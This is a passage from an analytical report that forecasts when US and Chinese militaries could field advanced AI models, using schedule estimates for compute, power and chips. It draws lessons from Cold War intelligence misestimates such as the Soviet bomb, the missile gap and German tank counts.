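|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the companies | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Installation on classified networks and approval | 2 | 6 | 18 | 7.3 |
| First units trained and using it regularly | 1 | 3 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Total | | | | 14.8 |

The standard deviation of the total is 3.7 months. The central date is March 2028, with an 80% range from November 2027 to August 2028. Anthropic's Claude went from a partnership with Palantir to combat use through Maven in about 15 months, which is consistent with this forecast, although the inputs are partly based on that case.

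Network installation and approval take half the time. If AI agents halved that step by doing the compliance work, the central date would move to December 2027. Faster construction would not change the date, because this forecast involves no construction. A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan would not delay it either, as long as the existing data centers kept running.

To train its own working-week model, the government would need 290,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 5% of the roughly 6.1 million that Epoch AI estimates five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, 1.7 million of them at OpenAI. The training run and the trials before it might add six to nine months, though preparing the networks in the meantime would offset part of that.

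### A new American military campus

Next, suppose the Army uses its January 2027 round of proposals to get a secure 100-megawatt data center on one of its bases. The longest time for power is 60 months, the Army's limit for developers to reach full power after signing a lease.

| Step | Shortest | Most likely | Longest | Mean, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, environmental review and lease | 6 | 11 | 24 | 12.3 |
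| Power (parallel) | 9 | 18 | 60 | 23.5 |
| Building (parallel) | 12 | 14 | 24 | 15.3 |
| Chips (parallel) | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10.0 |
| Installation and testing | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Security approval and first use | 2 | 6 | 18 | 7.3 |

Power usually arrives last, but not always. On the standard formula for the larger of two bell-curve quantities, the later of power and building takes 24.3 months on average, slightly longer than power alone. The chips almost never make a difference. The total is:

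12.3 + 24.3 + 4.5 + 7.3 ≈ 48.5 months

The central date is January 2031, with an 80% range from February 2030 to December 2031. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $4.4 billion, and Epoch AI's table suggests that a project of that size takes a year or two. This forecast has about 41 months passing before the security work starts, because the Army's selection process comes first and the power estimate allows for a long wait.

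Halving the construction time would bring the campus forward by less than a month, because the finished building would still lack electricity. Using a developer with turbines already on order would help much more. If power took 12 months instead of 23.5, construction would become the last step to finish, and the campus could open about nine months earlier.

In a war over Taiwan, chips would be the last component to arrive. If they took 36 months instead of ten, the central estimate for the campus's opening date would slip by about a year. The project could also be cancelled, given how little interest earlier offers of federal land attracted. If there is a 25% chance that the campus never opens, the chance that it opens by January 2031 falls from about 50% to 37.5%.

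### China on domestic chips alone

The last case is a Chinese military model trained and run entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power a year as Nvidia, names high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. No Chinese company can yet make that memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), though the memory maker CXMT has reportedly begun an early production run. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but doesn't disclose who makes it.

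If China made 400,000 H100-equivalents a year and the project got a fifth of them, the project would collect 100,000 in 15 months. It would need three months if it got every chip the country made, and it might need 42 months if it had to wait for a domestic memory industry.

China could build a project of this size. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans a site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100s. However, DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models, and leading Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips for training.

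| Step | Shortest | Most likely | Longest | Mean, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with memory (parallel) | 3 | 15 | 42 | 17.5 |
| Building and power (parallel) | 3 | 9 | 20 | 9.8 |
| Installation and software | 2 | 5 | 15 | 6.2 |
| Trial runs and training | 3 | 7 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Approval, data and first use | 3 | 9 | 18 | 9.5 |

The later of the two parallel steps takes 18.0 months on average, and the total is 41 months. That gives a central date of June 2030 and an 80% range from September 2029 to March 2031.

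The training run would start around the beginning of 2029, after the compute requirement had fallen for two years. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilization, the run would take 43 days if the requirement fell threefold a year and 152 days if it fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. That difference is less than four months, much less than the uncertainty about memory. But if the working-week standard takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the runs would take seven months and just over two years, and in the slower case the project would need more chips.

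Faster construction would again save less than a month. If war or tighter controls cut off foreign equipment and materials, and the chips took twice as long, the central date would slip by about 17 months, to late 2031. A war might also persuade Beijing to give the project all the chips. If memory was available, the building would then be the last step to finish, and the date would come roughly eight months earlier.

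Nearly all of this delay comes from the requirement to train a model. If the army instead ran an existing Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips, it could get the 20,000 H100-equivalents needed for 100,000 agents in about three months. An open model that met the standard would probably be available by the autumn of 2027 at the latest. Installation and fielding would then take until the summer of 2028, two years earlier than with training and only a few months after the American date.

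| Forecast | Central date | 80% range | Longest step | If AI halves building time | If war cuts supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, existing compute | March 2028 | Nov. 2027–Aug. 2028 | Network installation and approval | No change | No change at first |
| US, new military campus | January 2031 | Feb. 2030–Dec. 2031 | Power | Less than a month earlier | About a year later |
| China, domestic chips only | June 2030 | Sept. 2029–March 2031 | Chips and memory | Less than a month earlier | About 17 months later |

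The ranges are probably too narrow because they rest on the assumptions that the steps are independent, that no step takes longer than its longest estimate, and that no project is cancelled. A computer simulation that draws thousands of random durations could allow for linked delays, longer overruns and cancellation, but its results would still depend on the same guesses.

### How published forecasts compare

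Most published forecasts cover only some of these steps. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the largest two or three companies would each have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its capacity would have to grow 2.9- to 3.4-fold a year to reach that range. Its capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the forecast still looks possible.

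AI 2027's forecast for China looks much too high. It predicts that China will keep about 12% of the world's AI compute and unify it in a single national effort. If 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents is 15–20% of the world total, that total is about 100 million, and China would have about 12 million by the end of 2027. China's industry ministry is aiming for the equivalent of 5 to 10 million in 2030.

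SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than Epoch AI about China's chip production. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend chips a year if SMIC made nothing else. Both can be right, because the chips also need memory, which those wafers don't supply. If domestic memory reached volume production in 2027, the chip step in the Chinese forecast could shrink from 17.5 months to well under a year.

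For the United States, Berg and Ho compare their pooled run of late 2027 with an earlier Epoch AI report, which found that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until runs reached 3 × 10^29 FLOP around 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together held only 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This helps explain the difference, because a project that could take chips from other uses would have far more compute than any one developer.

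Most AI questions on prediction platforms are about companies. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that a group within a for-profit corporation will develop the first AGI. If they are right, the earliest date at which most governments could field AGI will depend on when private developers build it. The median forecast for the time from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. A military campus that takes four years to build could therefore open when the most advanced AI is very different from what it was when construction began.

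The forecast for will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, was 6% in November 2025. Only 59 people had answered. The question is also about companies with military power of their own, so the forecast is little help in estimating when a government's forces will use a company's model.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is the closest match to a measurable step. Forecasters predict separately whether an American and a non-American organization will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The question is resolved using developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates, and the model's publication date determines whether it meets the deadline. If a military trained such a model in secret, the question would remain unresolved or resolve as "no", so even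 a well-calibrated crowd would be forecasting only publicly known models.

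## How estimates of rivals' buildups have gone wrong, and what to watch

Early in the Cold War, American intelligence agencies put the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years too late. Later, their main projection of the number of Soviet long-range missiles was more than twenty times too high. An earlier estimate of German tank production was much more accurate because the analysts had physical evidence of output.

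### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, a CIA report had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the agency's first estimate, a range of 1950 to 1953 made in October 1946, was closer. Further analysis moved the date toward the end of that range. By July 1948, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, analysts thought it only "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950, which was still about ten months after the actual test.

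With few sources inside the Soviet Union, the analysts based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor. The United States had started its first such reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and concluded that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

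The interval that analysts took from the American program, from first reactor to first bomb test, turned out to be about right for the Soviets. Their first reactor started in December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. Steury argues that the American experience was a poor guide because the Soviets had spies in the Manhattan Project, help from German scientists, published American research and the knowledge that a bomb could work. But those advantages may have offset a weaker industry. The analysts' starting point was only six months late, so most of the error in the 1953 date must have come from something else.

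That was probably uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. Analysts also expected export controls on equipment to slow the program. But the Soviets were already mining usable low-grade ore in the Urals.

A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, provided strong evidence of this. In January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that known Soviet ore reserves couldn't support such a program, and they didn't revise their estimate of the reserves.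 They could have inferred instead that the Soviets had access to more ore than estimated, since a government that orders that much calcium probably knows where it will get the ore.

They also had better information about heavy-water reactors than about graphite reactors. A State Department note on the CIA estimate of July 1949 reports proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they couldn't have a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts had not heard even a rumor that the Soviets were producing reactor-grade graphite, though they did not rule it out. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

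As late as 1950, the CIA's analysts did not believe that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project had helped at all. Some also paid little attention to new scientific intelligence. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that a CIA paper repeated the estimate of 1953 for the first Soviet bomb three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

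### The missile gap

A decade later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a belief known as the "missile gap".

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM force projected |
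|---|---|
| December 1957, all agencies | 500 missiles by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960, all agencies | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| August 1960, Air Force | About 200 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Actual | At most 6 launch pads in mid-1961 |

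The first two estimates come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The actual figure comes from RussianSpaceWeb, which counts four pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two at the Tyuratam test range. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the United States was probably ahead from 1959.

The analysts were right that the Soviets had a working missile and the industry to build more, but they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many as they usefully could. The first Soviet ICBM was cumbersome and needed huge launch sites, so in about 1958 the leadership apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

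Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. He announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The American armed services also had a stake in the estimates. The Air Force, which would get much of the money for American missiles and bombers, gave the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Their figure was closest to the truth but still about eight times too high, so averaging the services' estimates or picking the middle one wouldn't have given the right answer.

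The agencies disagreed about what the lack of confirmed launch sites meant. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the August 1960 estimate, acknowledges that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site outside the test range. Most agencies thought this proved little, because they could see so little of the Soviet Union. The Army's intelligence chief objected that ignoring negative evidence led to estimates that were too high.

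Both positions can be right, depending on how much of the country analysts can see. Suppose the Soviets had 150 launchers in about 19 randomly scattered complexes of eight. If spy planes had covered 5% of the likely area, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^19, or 38%, so finding none would be weak evidence against 150 launchers. By September 1961, with help from satellites, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the likely area and had found only five confirmed or possible complexes. If there were 19, the chance of finding five or fewer with 50% coverage would be about 3%.

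The agencies then changed their method as well as their numbers. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they projected the force for mid-1963 from construction sites and the time needed to finish them. For the high estimate, they took 25 existing launchers and added eight complexes under construction and four about to start, each with eight launchers:

25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121

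They rounded this to 125. The low estimate was about 75, based on ten existing launchers and eight complexes. An analyst can do the same for AI by counting the data centers under construction and applying measured lead times, though this count would miss hidden sites.

### Counting German tanks

In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began estimating German arms production from markings on captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the analysts started with tires and moved on to tanks, trucks and rockets.

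The simplest version of the method assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and that the enemy captures k of them at random. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, show that the highest captured number will on average be k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to m, the highest number actually observed, and solving for N gives the estimate:

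N = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

Suppose the captured tanks are numbered 14, 23, 41, 52 and 60. Then m is 60, k is 5, and the estimate is 60 × 1.2 − 1 = 71. The five captured tanks leave 55 unseen numbers below 60, an average of 11 per captured tank. The formula adds another 11 above the highest. With only five tanks, an error of about 12 in either direction would be normal.

If the first serial number is also unknown, the analyst uses s, the difference between the highest and lowest captured numbers:

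N = s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

Here s is 46, and the estimate is 68. The results for actual German production were much better than those of conventional intelligence.

| Month | Tanks actually built, by German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

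The comparison is slightly unfair, because the conventional figures date from August 1942 and the serial-number work began the following year. The work was also messier than the formula, because the analysts had to estimate gaps in the chassis numbers. The Germans gave each tank model its own block of numbers and often left part of the block unused. Gearbox numbers were easier to work with because they had no gaps.

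The Western Allies sometimes needed very few captured tanks to estimate German production accurately. Shortly before the Normandy landings in 1944, they had examined only two Panther tanks. Numbers on the tires showed roughly how many molds the tire makers had, and British manufacturers knew how many tires a mold could make. Analysts estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the true number was 276.

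The method failed when analysts counted the wrong part. Based on components, they estimated that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept the total to 6,000 or fewer. Counting China's AI chips without checking the memory supply would repeat the mistake. A modern manufacturer can also defeat the basic formula by assigning serial numbers at random.

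### Forecasts about Chinese chips

In 2023, Huawei released a phone whose processor surprised many people outside the chip industry. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the processor with its 7-nanometer process. US export controls aimed to keep China from making chips at 14 nanometers or below, according to Bits&Chips (2023).

There had been public warning signs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions* points out that SMIC mentioned the process in 2020. In 2022, TechInsights reported finding an earlier version in a bitcoin-mining chip. Analysts therefore knew that SMIC could make such chips, but TRT World's *Chip wars* reports that few expected it to make them on a commercial scale.

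| Expectation in 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Profitable production in volume was doubtful, and the new phones might be a small fraction of Huawei's sales (CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*) | By February 2026, China was making just under 20,000 advanced wafers a month, by Nikkei's estimate |
| SMIC could reach 5 nanometers with its existing type of machine, but with lower yields and higher costs (TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*) | SMIC makes 5-nanometer-class chips |
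| A Chinese company would sell a lithography machine for 28-nanometer chips by the end of 2023 (the company's own expectation, cited by CSIS) | Chinese immersion machines entered limited production in July 2026 |
| A Chinese EUV machine was "some time" away (CSIS) | A prototype existed by early 2025 but had not made a working chip by the end of that year |

CSIS's doubts about profit may still have been justified. But TechInsights noted at the time that Beijing might accept losses for the sake of self-sufficiency, so profitability was a poor guide to how many chips China would make. The EUV forecast can't be scored because "some time" fits almost any outcome. If forecasters instead give probabilities with dates, such as a 20% chance of a working EUV-made chip by the end of 2028, their accuracy can be judged over many forecasts.

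In these few cases, outside observers underestimated what China could do with the machines it had, while a Chinese toolmaker was too optimistic about building new ones. That is a reason to forecast the two separately.

### How the same errors could affect AI forecasts

| Error | Past example | Possible error in an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Treating capacity as intention | Soviet ICBMs | Assuming that China will use all its advanced wafers for AI chips and give the chips to the military |
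| Assuming that a rival will follow one's own path | The heavy emphasis on high-grade uranium | Assuming that China can't train a strong model without EUV machines or a gigawatt data center |
| Overlooking espionage | The Soviet bomb | Leaving out the possibility that a state steals a model and skips the training run |
| Trusting announcements | Khrushchev's claim of mass production | Treating a chip's launch date as the date when large quantities are available |
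| Ignoring the estimator's interests | The Air Force's missile estimates | Accepting a company's estimate of China's progress without asking what the company wants from the government |

Interests can bias an estimate in either direction. An AI company seeking public money benefits if officials think China is close behind. A chip company that wants to sell to China benefits if officials think export controls have failed, and a supporter of the controls benefits if they seem to be working.

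American analysts predicted the Soviet atomic bomb too late and the Soviet missile buildup too early, so shifting every forecast in the same direction would have reduced one error and increased the other. It is more useful to identify which assumption most affects the predicted date and what evidence would change that assumption.

### What to watch

The Bitterfeld calcium was good evidence because it had few other plausible uses and the quantity was large. Most signs of an AI buildup are more ambiguous, since data centers and chip plants also serve civilians.

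| Sign | What it helps to date | How a state could fake or hide it, or how it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of chipmaking tools | New fab capacity, often a year or more ahead | Companies can stockpile tools, buy through intermediaries, or lack the other machines needed for a complete line |
| Wafer output | Chip supply over the next few months | Company totals can mix old and advanced chips, and say nothing about yield or memory |
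| Orders for turbines and transformers | Power for a new site | A buyer can use a front company, resell the equipment or use existing grid power |
| Satellite images of sites | Construction and cooling capacity | A state can build empty shells or put chips inside existing factories |
| Budget lines | The decision to start and the planned scale | A state can keep spending secret or announce money that it never spends |
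| Movement of engineers | Early work on new tools or models | Engineers can work under false names, and hiring them does not guarantee success |

Several weak signs can reinforce one another if they come from separate sources. In 1946, letters home from a shared Moscow post office box helped Western intelligence work out that a team of German uranium specialists was in the Soviet Union. One of the specialists later sent a letter postmarked Elektrostal, the town where the Bitterfeld calcium was going. The letters showed where the team worked and the calcium gave an idea of the scale of the work, but neither showed how close the Soviets were to a bomb.

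Analysts should watch the step likely to finish last. For a Chinese military model trained on domestic chips, evidence that a memory-chip plant is working could move the forecast by months, while a new data center in Inner Mongolia would barely change it. For an American military data center campus, a signed turbine contract would be more informative than a photograph of the finished building.

### A worked update

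Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false)

Take the forecast that China could field a model trained on domestic chips by June 2030, an average of 41 months after a decision in January 2027. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that China starts making high-bandwidth memory in volume by the end of 2027. In that case the project takes 33 months on average. Otherwise it takes 45 months. These numbers reproduce the original forecast:

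1/3 × 33 + 2/3 × 45 = 41 months

Now suppose that customs records from 2027 show a Chinese memory maker importing many of the machines that stack memory chips. An analyst thinks the chance of seeing this is 60% if volume production is coming by the end of the year and 20% if it isn't. The old odds are 1 to 2, and the evidence multiplies them by three:

1/2 × 0.6/0.2 = 3/2

Odds of 3 to 2 mean a probability of 60%. The new average is 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 45 = 37.8 months, so the forecast moves from June 2030 to late February 2030. The table adds two more invented pieces of evidence, each applied to the result of the row above.

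| Evidence | Chance if memory comes by end of 2027 | Chance if it comes later | New probability of memory by end of 2027 | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of stacking machines | 60% | 20% | 60% | Late February 2030 |
| The company announces mass production | 90% | 60% | 69% | Late January 2030 |
| New AI processors, taken apart in early 2028, contain only old foreign memory | 30% | 90% | 43% | Late April 2030 |

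The announcement moves the forecast by only about a month, because a company might well make it even if production were not ready. The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the company announced mass production merely because the machines had arrived, counting both would overstate the evidence.

The estimate should also account for possible deception. If the company might buy the machines just to stockpile them, or to convince the United States that export controls had failed, the chance of seeing the imports without volume production might be 40% instead of 20%. The imports alone would then raise the probability from 33% to 43%, and the forecast would move by only about five weeks.

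If an analyst gives a possibility zero probability, no later evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, because any multiple of zero is zero. The CIA's analysts came close to this mistake when they treated their estimate of Soviet uranium as settled and let it override the evidence from the calcium shipments. A forecaster should therefore keep some probability, perhaps 5 or 10%, for routes that the schedule leaves out, such as a stolen model or a large supply of smuggled chips.
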